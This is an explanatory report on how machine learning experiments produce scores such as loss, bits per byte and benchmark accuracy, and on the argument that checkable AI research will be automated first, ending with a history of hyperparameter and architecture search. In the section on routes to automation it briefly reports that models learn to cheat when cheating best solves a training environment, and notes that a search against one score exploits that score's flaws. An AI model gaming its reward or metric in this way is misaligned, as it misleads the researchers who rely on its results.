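# Automatic feedback signals in machine learning experiments as a basis for automation

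## How a machine learning experiment produces a score

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour by fitting adjustable numbers to examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An experiment usually means training one such program, called a model, under chosen conditions and then measuring it. The measurement tends to be a single number, such as how well the model predicts text that was not in its training data or what share of a fixed set of questions it answers correctly. A computer can calculate this number without anyone reading the model's output. An automatically computed result that a researcher or another program uses to decide what to do next is a feedback signal. The ready supply of such signals is a large part of why many people expect machines to take over AI research early.

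Whether it is a good reason depends on what goes into the number.

### The parts of an experiment

*Manacá-1B* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a training run small enough to examine in full. The researchers trained a language model for Brazilian Portuguese from scratch on two graphics processors and published the code and the full log. A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a short chunk of text, typically a word or part of one.

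The data came to about 20.1 billion tokens, of which 73% were general web text, 24% legal and legislative documents, and 3% Wikipedia. The model was a neural network with 24 layers and 1.72 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher fixes before training and that are not learned. They include the number of layers and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Menezes and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 updates, then gradually lowered it to 0.00003. The seed, 1234 in their run, is the number from which the computer derives a run's random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the documents. Changing only the seed gives a slightly different model, and so a slightly different score.

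The training run repeats one step 20,000 times. In each step, the model predicts every next token in a batch of about 2.1 million tokens, and the program calculates which way to move each weight to improve those predictions, then moves it slightly in that direction. The run processes about 42 billion tokens in total, so the model goes through its corpus roughly twice. Finally, the program evaluates the model by keeping the weights fixed and scoring it on data that it did not train on.

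An experiment to find out whether a change helps needs two runs of the recipe, one with the change and one without it. The experimenter keeps everything else the same and compares the two scores.

### Cross-entropy loss

The number that training pushes down is the loss. For language models it is normally the cross-entropy, the average surprise at the next token:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

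N is the number of tokens in the text, the sum runs over all of them, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given the tokens before it. A token adds 0 to the sum if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability was 1/2, and 4.6 if it was 1/100. These values are in nats because they use the natural logarithm. The base-2 logarithm gives bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The true probabilities give the lowest expected loss, so a model cannot improve on them by being overconfident or by hedging too much.

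A natural starting point for the scale is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that this loss is exactly ln V. The Brazilian model has a vocabulary of 64,128 tokens, which gives 11.07 nats. Its logged training loss starts at 11.41, slightly worse than uniform guessing, and ends at 2.48. On text kept out of training, its final loss was 2.07 nats. Since e^2.07 is about 8, the model was on average about as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

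### Reading a loss curve

Researchers plot the loss against the number of updates. In a healthy run the curve drops steeply and then flattens, though the loss may still fall further after the curve looks flat. Menezes and colleagues measured the loss on held-out text every 1,000 updates, found it still falling slightly when the training schedule ended, and inferred that more training tokens would likely have lowered it further. As the loss falls, the model's writing improves. Li, Fung and Huang tracked another model of 1.7 billion weights through about 20 billion tokens and matched successive levels of loss to stages in its progress from incoherent to fluent text.

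*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open language models, defines loss spikes as sharp, transient jumps in an otherwise smoothly falling curve, and cites work that links them to aggressive learning rates. In the simplest picture of the mechanism, a weight sits on the side of a valley, and each update moves it towards the floor by its distance from the floor times the learning rate times the curvature of the valley. If the product of learning rate and curvature is below 1, the weight stops short of the floor. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots but still ends up closer than before. Above 2, it lands further from the floor than it started, and the next step takes it further still.

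*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows this with a two-weight model. At a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and then the weights settle in a flatter region, where the curvature is 2.01 and the product of learning rate and curvature is back under 2. At a high enough learning rate, the weights never settle and the loss diverges. Whether the spikes in large runs have this cause is an open question, according to the paper.

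Most spikes do little harm. In the Brazilian run, the loss recovered from each of the handful of spikes within an update or two. When the loss doesn't recover, engineers intervene. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's team saw roughly 20 spikes while training its 540-billion-weight PaLM model. Each time, the team went back to a copy of the weights saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch that had set off the spike. A program can do part of the monitoring. The rule in *K2-V2* (2025) flags any step whose loss is more than five typical fluctuations above the recent median, and the engineers on that project abandoned some branches of the run that diverged and restarted from a point before the divergence. Even a long period of normal loss doesn't guarantee that a run will stay stable. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied runs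 that train well for a prolonged period and then diverge permanently, after rounding errors in the model's output layer have grown without showing in the loss curve.

To see the remaining pattern, overfitting, you need loss curves for both the training data and held-out data. The training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss starts to rise, which means the model is memorising its examples at the expense of learning anything that carries over to new text. The upward turn matters more than which curve is higher. In the Brazilian run, the held-out loss stayed below the noisier training loss throughout and never turned upward.

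### From loss to bits per byte

Loss per token is hard to compare across models because the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, differs from model to model. A model with longer tokens makes fewer, harder predictions per page, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the whole page equally well.

The usual remedy is to measure loss per byte, the unit in which computers store text (one per letter in plain English). For example, a model might have a loss of 2.9 nats per token and a tokenizer that averages 4.2 bytes per token. Dividing 2.9 by 0.693 converts the loss to 4.18 bits per token, and dividing that by 4.2 gives about 0.996 bits per byte (BPB). A second model, whose tokenizer averages 5 bytes per token, might give the same text the same total probability. Its loss would be 3.45 nats per token, which looks much worse, but its BPB would also be about 0.996.

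This works because the amount of information in a text is the same however one segments it, as Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019) put it in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*. Changing the tokenizer changes the number of tokens in a text but not the number of bytes. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) therefore describes BPB as directly comparable across tokenizers, which is the common view.

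Two models that make the same predictions get the same BPB, whatever their vocabularies, but Schaeffer and Koyejo point out that two models that have learned nothing do not. Tokenizers build their vocabularies from frequent strings, so even a model that gives every token equal probability favours common text. On English web text this advantage is largest at a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens, and two published tokenizers of 200,000 tokens each differ by 0.88 BPB when used with untrained models. That gap is much larger than the hundredths of a BPB over which researchers usually compare trained models. A BPB comparison across vocabularies therefore shows which combination of tokenizer and model encodes the text in fewer bits, but not how much of that advantage comes from the model. Using the same tokenizer for both models removes this problem.

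### Three portions of data

A score on the training data would reward memorising, so researchers set aside a validation set and a test set before training starts. They use the validation set to make choices such as the learning rate, the architecture and when to stop training. They use the test set for a final check after making those choices. The two sets are separate because picking the best of many attempts by validation score selects partly for luck on that data, and researchers need fresh data to see how much of the score was luck.

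The portions can be very unequal. Choe and colleagues trained on 99 of the 100 parts of a standard corpus of about a billion words. They cut the remaining part into 50 pieces and used one for validation and another for the test, so each was a five-thousandth of the whole. Validation sets for current models cover more kinds of text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses one from the open OLMo 3 project, which has 18,523 documents and mixes books, web pages, scientific papers, Reddit posts, computer code and Wikipedia.

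In competitions on the website Kaggle, entrants repeatedly check their progress against one held-out set, with a public ranking, while the organisers use a separate test set only once, to decide who wins (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019).

### Benchmarks and accuracy

A test set becomes a benchmark when competing teams share it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes the method as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training portion, and ranking the models on the test portion. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) repeats the description of this practice as machine learning's "iron rule", since the case for a new method depends largely on whether it beats the best earlier score.

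A language model benchmark is now usually a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule and no training set. The most common score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. Deciding what counts as right is hard because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain a widely used program for running benchmarks, list ways to handle this in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). Researchers can match the answer against a reference string, or run a proof or program through a checker if one exists, but most often they turn the task into multiple choice. For example, one question in the school-science benchmark ARC is which piece of safety equipment keeps mould spores out of the lungs, and the options are safety goggles, a breathing mask, rubber gloves and a lead apron. The evaluation program counts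 the item as correct if the model gives the breathing mask the highest probability.

A benchmark score depends on choices that the final percentage doesn't show. The evaluation program can list the answer options under letters and score the letter, or show only the question and score the text of each answer. Biderman and colleagues tested both styles on the harder part of ARC. With lettered options instead of the question alone, Mistral-7B's score rose from 50.1% to 72.4%, while Falcon-7B's fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about the level of random guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, averaging over questions instead of over subjects changes the result by several percentage points. Two benchmark scores can be compared only if the same program produced both with the same prompts.

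### Pretraining and post-training

So far this report has discussed pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict large collections of text. A pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers add those abilities in post-training. A guide to one small open code base, hosted on Mintlify, describes the usual stages. Supervised training on examples teaches the model conversation patterns and tool use. Reinforcement learning can follow, strengthening whatever behaviour earns a high reward.

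Held-out bits per byte (BPB) suits pretraining because the whole task there is predicting text. After post-training, researchers want to know what the model can do when asked, so they rely more on task scores.

### What arrives when

Andrej Karpathy wrote the *nanochat* code base to train small language models cheaply, and his workflow shows the order in which the signals arrive. He changes the code, trains a 12-layer model for about five minutes, and looks at the plots to see whether the change helped.

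The first signal is the loss, which training already computes at every update. It gives early warning that a run has broken and a rough idea of whether a run is ahead of or behind the previous one at the same point.

The validation BPB at the end of the run is best suited to comparing two recipes, because it is measured on held-out text after the training schedule has finished. Programs also measure it during the run, on less text. The model card of *nanochat d24 base champion*, a version that a hobbyist trained on one consumer graphics card, lists about 524,000 tokens for the periodic check and about 21 million for the final one. The final BPB was 0.801 on training text and 0.920 on validation text, so the training figure alone would have made the model look considerably better than it was.

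Benchmark scores come last, since a half-trained or very small model often does no better than chance on them. Karpathy's settings for quick experiments run the benchmark suite, CORE, only on the final step. CORE bears more directly than BPB on what people want from a model, and the two can disagree, so a lower loss does not guarantee a more skilful model. In March 2026, a switch to a different training dataset cut the time nanochat needs to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Validation BPB improved from 0.746 to 0.719, while CORE fell from 0.2602 to 0.2571. This one case is weak evidence, because the second run was shorter and the new dataset may have changed the validation text.

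### One decision

Suppose a researcher has a small model that trains in five minutes with a learning rate of 0.0003 and scores 0.996 BPB on the validation set. She raises the learning rate to 0.0004, keeps the data, seed, tokenizer and training time the same, and trains the model again. The loss falls without a spike, and the new score is 0.991. Lower is better, so she uses 0.0004 as the starting point for her next experiment, a decision that a ten-line script could have made by comparing the two scores.

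The improvement is 0.005 BPB, or about 0.015 nats per token, and the decision to keep the change depends on several assumptions. A different random seed might have reversed the order of the two runs. The evaluation code must have worked the same way both times, on text that was not in the training data. If the researcher plans to use the setting in a model a thousand times larger, she is assuming that the better learning rate for five minutes of training is also better for several weeks. She is also assuming that a model that predicts this text slightly better will be better at whatever she wants it for. And if this is the two-hundredth change she has judged on the same validation set, some of the gains she has kept may not carry over to other text.

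## The argument that checkable work is automated first

Once the researcher in the last example had her two scores, choosing between the learning rates took no judgement. The checkable-work argument is that if much of AI research comes down to decisions like hers, a program that can think of changes, try them and compare the scores could do much of the research, and could do so sooner than it could take over work whose results a person has to read and weigh. Jack Clark reached a strong version of this conclusion in *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter Import AI. He gave about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to train its own successor without human involvement.

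Written out, the argument has six premises:

1. Experiments that return a number settle much of AI research.
2. The number is cheap and arrives quickly.
3. Differences in the number are real, and don't come from chance or from errors in the code or data.
4. The number tracks what researchers want, at the scale they care about.
5. It still does so when a system optimises against it.
6. The work that returns no number is small, or the rest can go ahead without it.

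Premises 2 to 5 have to hold for the same experiment, which is difficult. A researcher who doubts that a difference is real can repeat both runs with ten seeds, but the comparison then takes ten times as much compute. If she doubts that a five-minute run predicts anything about a large model, she can train a larger one, but the experiment is then no longer fast.

### Two routes from a score to automation

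A system can use the metric to guide a search. It proposes a change, runs the experiment and uses the score to pick the next change, while its own weights stay fixed. Developers can also use the metric as the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights as it trains on many research tasks. They can then use the trained model on other problems.

Search requires a metric for the specific problem being solved, but the result doesn't have to work on other problems. Training requires many scored problems, and the resulting skill may not transfer to others, but if it does, developers can apply it to a problem that has no metric. *rethinking verifiability* draws a similar line between a coding task that comes with its own tests and a problem for which there is only a dataset of related problems with known answers, as in competition mathematics.

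Reinforcement learning can also take far more machine time than a search. If each experiment takes five minutes, one machine can test 100 changes in a little over eight hours, but it would need nearly a year for reinforcement learning that required 100,000 scored attempts. A flawed metric does more lasting damage in training because it shapes the model. Clark points out that when cheating is the best way to solve a training environment, the model learns to cheat. In a search, a flawed metric spoils one result, which someone may catch on inspection.

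### Verifier's law

A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Jason Wei calls this asymmetry of verification in a July 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. According to his "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The law is about training, but Wei's main example, Google's AlphaEvolve, is a search. He describes it as a clever form of guess-and-check on one problem at a time, where the solution need not be useful elsewhere because the problem is worth solving for its own sake.

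Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions. The table applies them to a five-minute training run, a frontier run (the training of a company's largest new model) and a drug trial.

| Wei's condition | Five-minute run | Frontier run | Drug trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, if the aim is a lower BPB | Yes for the loss; people disagree about what makes the finished model good | Mostly; investigators name an outcome, such as survival, in advance |
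| Fast: a check takes a few seconds | No, minutes | No, weeks or months | No, often years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes, given enough processors | No, one run takes up a large share of a company's computing | Hardly; every trial needs its own patients |
| Low noise: the check follows the quality of the solution closely | Doubtful; luck can decide small differences, and the model is tiny | Better, since this is the model people want, but there is usually no repeat run to show the luck | Good, if the trial is large and measures what patients care about |
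| Continuous reward: solutions can differ by degrees | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an average over patients |

The five-minute run fits best overall, though it still takes about a hundred times longer than the standard of a few seconds. Its weak point is noise, and Wei's noise condition covers both chance variation and the use of a five-minute model as a stand-in for the one the researcher wants. Using a stand-in is part of what makes the run quick enough for automated search. A three-year drug trial takes about 300,000 times as long, and much of that time goes into reducing both problems, because investigators treat many patients and wait until the outcome that matters has had time to occur.

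A task can be checkable without being cheap to check, important, or validly scored. A frontier run produces a usable score but is expensive. Sudoku is checkable and cheap to check but unimportant. When *nanochat* switched datasets, its validation bits per byte (BPB) improved but its benchmark score slipped, so a number can be checkable, cheap to obtain and about something important, yet still be a doubtful guide to what the model can do. Wei's law is mostly about whether tasks are checkable and cheap to check. Extending it to AI research also requires that the checkable tasks be the important ones and that their scores be valid.

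Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks were easy to verify and that AI has since solved most of them. He adds that a benchmark that fails his first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. That seems right, but it weakens his evidence. If researchers rarely build benchmarks for tasks that are hard to check, the record contains few such tasks for comparison, and we can't tell from it whether checkability made the difference. The law as worded is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that any easily checked problem AI has failed to solve is impossible.

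His remark about preparation holds up better. People can make a task more checkable by doing work up front, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. Creating a validation set and a scoring script is the same kind of preparation. Someone has to decide what to measure and build the measurement, and afterwards each check takes only machine time. The ease of checking in premise 2 refers only to these later checks, not to the work of preparing them.

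### Whether checking is easier than producing

Machine learning experiments are an odd fit for asymmetry of verification, because an idea often takes longer to test than to propose. Proposing a learning rate of 0.0004 takes a second, but testing it takes five minutes, or weeks on a large model. Wei gives a similar example, in which anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

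John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, goes further in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. The belief that checking is easier than solving owes much of its appeal to computer science, where NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve. Wentworth replies that this makes checking easier only among problems that are easy to check. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

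Several commenters thought he had set the checker an unfair task, because in practice the checker can demand a proof along with the program and send back anything too hard to follow. Others argued from everyday delegation that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that auditors often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. The reply was that reviewers cope only because nobody expects them to catch every error, and that an adversary will look for the errors they miss. Defenders of delegation answered that it is usually easy to confirm a security flaw once someone has pointed it out, so AI systems could help by pointing flaws out. Another commenter objected that you can keep fixing the flaws a system finds without ever having good reason to believe that none are left.

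The two sides also disagreed about what would count as evidence. One participant argued that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are truly hard to verify, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence of how common they are. The other answered that people can still look for flaws that take hours or expertise to confirm. He had read some entries in a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour and found the tricks easy to recognise once explained.

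Requiring a proof works well for programs but badly for experiments, because no proof can show that a learning rate will still be the better one in a model a thousand times larger. The researcher can measure one model on one text and check the result by running the experiment again. But she would like to claim that the change helps in general, including for models and data she hasn't tried. In that respect, her claim is more like the halting problem's claim about every program than a claim about one program.

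Still, the checkable-work argument doesn't need the general principle that Wentworth rejects. A keep-or-discard loop, which tries one change at a time and keeps it only if the metric improves, works whether a change is harder or easier to propose than to test. The test only has to be trustworthy and practical to run on every change. It stops being practical when people have to check work more slowly than it is produced. Martin Monperrus gives the example of scientific papers, which AI can now write in minutes but which each take reviewers hours. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and his remedy is automated verification. An experiment with a metric already has automated verification of its score, but not of the paper's claims about that score.

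Wentworth's side of the dispute is strongest on trustworthiness, especially against premise 5. A system that tests thousands of changes against one score is likely to find the score's flaws much as an adversary would, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he traces most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to whether solutions are generally easy to check. As Wentworth understands him, Christiano thinks they are, and that it is therefore reasonable to delegate a great deal of work to AI. Wentworth thinks most things he owns have flaws that could be fixed cheaply, but he doesn't know to look for them, so the makers have no reason to fix them. In the comments, he gives the example of a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If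 the product fails, a worker who made one connector can't tell whether his own part was good. Engineers are in a similar position when a training run combines a hundred changes and returns one number, unless they do further runs that remove the changes one by one.

Despite his scepticism, Wentworth expects AI systems to make AI algorithms more efficient by several powers of ten soon after they can write numerical algorithms better than people do. He reasons that if users can't easily tell that their software is bad, a lot of bad software must have survived, so these systems would find a great deal to improve. A commenter doubted that this follows, and thought it depended more on how much better than people the early systems would be. The gains Wentworth expects are in efficiency, which a computer can measure. His doubts are about delegating alignment, the work of making AI systems do what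 people want, where he thinks the people delegating don't know what to check.

### How much of AI research has a number

The public case for early automation rests heavily on premise 6. Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, argues that the field mostly advances when people scale up a system that works, see what breaks and fix it, which he calls "meat and potatoes" engineering. He doesn't think AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but he doubts it needs to. His essay mentions checkability mainly as a caveat. He warns that writing kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's arithmetic on a chip, is unusually suited to automation because its rewards are easy to verify, and he says mathematics and computer science may be exceptional in the same way.

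Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, takes a similar view in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from early 2026. He says research in practice is more often "the grinding pursuit of these little gains" than a search for new paradigms, and much of it reduces to software engineering. He imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for gains within the current approach and 200 look for new approaches. He thinks current models could plausibly do large parts of both jobs, but they "often fall down altogether" when it comes to interesting hypotheses. Ball also distinguishes automating the work from speeding up progress. He starts from an estimate that laboratories now improve the efficiency of their algorithms by 400% a year. Ten times as many researchers might raise that to 4,000%, which he thinks unlikely, or only to 480% if people are already finding most of the practical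 gains.

Anthropic's own reports fit the idea that work with a fixed score is automated first. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which each new Claude model must make a small training program run as fast as possible while the program still passes the same correctness checks. Anthropic set both the goal and the measure of success in advance. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The company also reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals. Even in Anthropic's study of agents that worked out how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people made most of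 the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from an expert workshop, describes the main objection to reading these results as a trend. People who expect slow progress may hold that the tasks AI has automated so far are "unusually easy to delineate, describe, and assess performance on". If so, fast progress on these tasks brings the field sooner to tasks that are harder to define and assess. The report also notes that AI evaluations contain very few "messy" tasks, those with vague specifications or success that is hard to measure, because clean tasks are easier to score. Wei's benchmark record has the same selection problem.

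Anthropic answers that AI doesn't need good research taste to speed things up a great deal, because direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work. How far this goes depends on a rule from computer science, Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s and the rest goes at its old pace, the whole goes faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If direction-setting is 5% of the work and AI makes the other 95% ten times faster, the whole goes about 6.9 times faster. If the 95% took no time at all, the whole would go 20 times faster. Either would be an enormous change, so the remaining 5% rules out full automation but doesn't refute the case for acceleration. The calculation also assumes that AI shortens the wait for experiments to finish, which is doubtful when computing power is scarce. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps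 creating new work that only people can do, so the 5% doesn't stay at 5%.

Measurements that could show how much work remains after checkable tasks are automated tend to leave that work out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks" under human direction. OpenAI reports rising success rates, but its charts exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, and it asked models for a better next step. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had room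 to improve, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. The rise is some evidence that models are improving at work with no obvious metric, although Anthropic had to create a metric for it by using another model as the judge.

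## Automated search in machine learning: hyperparameters, architectures and programs

Researchers were using programs to choose experiments by score long before language models could write code. The programs first chose hyperparameters, then neural network architectures, and later whole algorithms. Their choices often outperformed what people had found by hand. Researchers took longer to determine how much of this success came from the search and how much came from the set of options people had given it.

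### Hyperparameters

In grid search, a researcher lists a few values for each setting, and a program trains a model with every combination. Four values for each of seven settings require 16,384 training runs. Random search instead draws a value for each setting at random from a range, and it can stop whenever the budget runs out.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed why random search usually works better than grid search. Suppose the learning rate matters a great deal and a second setting hardly matters. A grid of nine runs tries only three learning rates, three times each, while nine random runs try nine. The gap grows with the number of settings. In an example from *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), with 60 runs and six settings, a grid tries about two values per setting, while random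 search tries 60.

Bergstra and Bengio tested the idea on eight image datasets for which earlier researchers had tuned small neural networks with grids averaging 100 runs. Eight random runs did as well or better. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how strongly each of the seven settings affected accuracy. Only one to four settings mattered on any one dataset. The learning rate was always important, but which other settings mattered varied between datasets, so no single grid would have been good for all of them.

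The arithmetic of random search is simple. If good settings fill a share v of the space, the chance that at least one of T runs lands among them is

P = 1 − (1 − v)ᵀ

With v at 5%, 60 runs have about a 95% chance of success. The number of settings doesn't appear in the formula, so adding ten irrelevant ones doesn't change how many runs are needed. Adding relevant ones shrinks v. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) considers the case where v halves with each relevant setting. A 95% chance of success then takes 47 runs with four such settings and more than 3,000 with ten.

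The result therefore depends on the ranges that people choose. When Bergstra and Bengio added options for preprocessing the images, many of the new combinations were harmful, and random search needed 32 runs instead of eight to beat the old grids consistently. With 64 runs or more, it found better models than it had without the preprocessing options.

Neither grid nor random search uses the first 49 results to pick the fiftieth run. Bayesian optimisation does. After each run, the program fits a cheap statistical model, the surrogate, which predicts the loss for untried settings and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The program then trains a model with the settings that have the highest expected improvement, adds the result to its records and fits the surrogate again. For a combination of settings x, the expected improvement is

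EI(x) = ∫ max(y* − y, 0) p(y | x) dy

Here y is the loss, p(y | x) is the surrogate's prediction of y, and y* is the loss to beat, often the best so far. Suppose the best model so far scores 0.996 bits per byte (BPB). The surrogate predicts almost exactly 0.995 for one candidate, an expected improvement of 0.001. For a second candidate, it predicts 0.990 or 1.010 with equal probability. The second candidate has a higher average predicted loss, but its expected improvement is half of 0.006, or 0.003, so the program tries it first.

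The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues introduced in 2011 in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, models the distribution of settings given the loss instead of the loss given the settings. It sorts the finished runs by loss and fits one distribution, l(x), to the settings of the best 15% and another, g(x), to the settings of the rest. It then draws 100 candidates from l(x) and runs the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x), which is the one most typical of the good runs relative to the rest. Under this model, that candidate also has the highest expected improvement of the 100.

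Bergstra and colleagues tested TPE on deep belief networks, an older kind of neural network, with 32 settings to choose. On a task of recognising convex shapes, the best model found by TPE had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 16.7% for a Gaussian process, a more conventional surrogate, 18.6% for experts working partly by hand, and 19.0% for random search. On rotated digits over photographic backgrounds, the error rates were 44.6%, 47.1%, 47.4% and 50.5%, in the same order. The automatic methods had up to 200 runs per task, while the experts used 82 on the first and 27 on the second, so the experts got more out of each run on the second task. Unlike the other automatic methods, TPE could search outside the ranges the researchers had set, which may explain some of its lead.

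Successive halving compares configurations, each a full set of hyperparameter values, and saves computing time by dropping poor ones early instead of training every model to the end. Despite its name, it can keep a third of the configurations at each round instead of half. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives a schedule that starts with 27 configurations.

| Round | Configurations | Epochs for each | Epochs in total |
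|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 4 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole schedule takes 324 epochs even if every round restarts training from scratch. Training all 27 configurations for 81 epochs would take 2,187. The schedule finds the best configuration only if it is already in the top third after three epochs, but a configuration with a low learning rate may start slowly and still be the best after 81.

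Hyperband runs several schedules because nobody knows beforehand how early it is safe to stop poor runs. In this example, the schedules range from starting 81 configurations at one epoch each to training five configurations to the end. On a small digit-recognition network, the one with 27 starting configurations was the best of the five schedules, and Hyperband did nearly as well as that schedule alone. On three larger image tasks, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. It was over ten times faster than Bayesian methods on one of the three, but on a dataset of house numbers the Bayesian methods performed about as well, and one that also stopped poor runs early did better.

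Hyperband picks its configurations at random, which *DEHB* (2021) notes can make it fall behind on longer searches. Newer methods, including DEHB, combine early stopping with proposals based on past results. Hyperparameter search is now ordinary practice, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* teaches economists grid, random, Bayesian and Hyperband search as standard tools.

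### Neural architectures

Neural architecture search extends the idea from a network's settings to its structure. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), one neural network, the controller, wrote the description of another. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller chose a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It also chose which earlier layers fed into it. A program then built the network, trained it for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small images in ten classes), and measured its accuracy on 5,000 validation images.

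That accuracy served as the reward R for training the controller. With m networks in a batch, the controller's weights move in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) (Rₖ − b)

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the choices that describe network k, and b is a running average of past rewards. If a network beats the average, the update makes its choices more likely, and if it falls short, less likely. No one has to know why a design worked.

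The search trained 12,800 network designs, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). Two surveys disagree on how long this took. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), which covers a thousand papers, reports two weeks, and *AutoML* (2019) reports 28 days. The total is therefore either 11,200 or 22,400 GPU-days for one small image task.

The final network had an error rate of 3.65%, slightly better than the 3.74% of a comparable network designed by people, though another hand-designed network had reached 3.46%. The 3.65% result depended partly on choices Zoph and Le made themselves. For this run, they fixed the positions of two pooling layers, which shrink the image as it passes through the network. They also had the controller design blocks of three layers to keep the search space manageable, and limited it to smaller numbers of filters. The resulting network had an error rate of 4.47%,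 which fell to 3.65% when they added 40 filters to every layer. They had also tuned the learning rate and other training settings with an ordinary grid search.

Later work looked for searches that needed less computation. In NASNet, the program designed a small block of layers, called a cell, and people decided how to stack copies of it. That search took 450 GPUs three to four days, according to *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019). *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) replaced the controller with a population of designs. The program repeatedly picks a few members, copies the best with a random change, and removes the oldest in the population, whatever its score. A design that scored well by luck is therefore eventually removed, and its descendants have to score well when the program trains them afresh. In a controlled comparison,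 evolution searched somewhat faster than reinforcement learning and ended with equally good models, though it still used 450 GPUs for a week.

Weight sharing saved more computation. ENAS (2018) trains one large network that contains every candidate. To score a candidate, it activates only that candidate's part of the network and uses the existing weights. DARTS also removes the separate trials. It mixes all the available operations at each connection, uses gradient descent to adjust their proportions along with the weights, and finally keeps the operations with the largest shares. One gradient-based method of this kind took less than four hours on a single GPU, almost 10,000 times less than NASNet. However, a candidate's accuracy with shared weights only approximates what it would reach with its own, so researchers retrain the winner from scratch.

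### The random baselines

Zoph and Le found that their controller did better than random search. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), the NASNet paper, found the same, with a lead of over one percentage point on CIFAR-10 for the best model. But it measured that lead after 20 epochs of training, and the random search trained every candidate equally long, without early stopping.

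Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search with early stopping. On CIFAR-10 it reached a test error of 2.85%, against a published 2.89% for ENAS. On Penn Treebank, a small language dataset, it reached a perplexity of 56.4, against 56.3 for ENAS. (Perplexity is e raised to the loss per token, so lower is better.) DARTS performed better than this baseline. Li and Talwalkar then combined random sampling with shared weights, which set a record for architecture search on Penn Treebank and came close to DARTS on CIFAR-10. They also reviewed 12 major-conference papers that introduced new search methods. None provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly, and most reported only the best architecture found, apparently from a single search.

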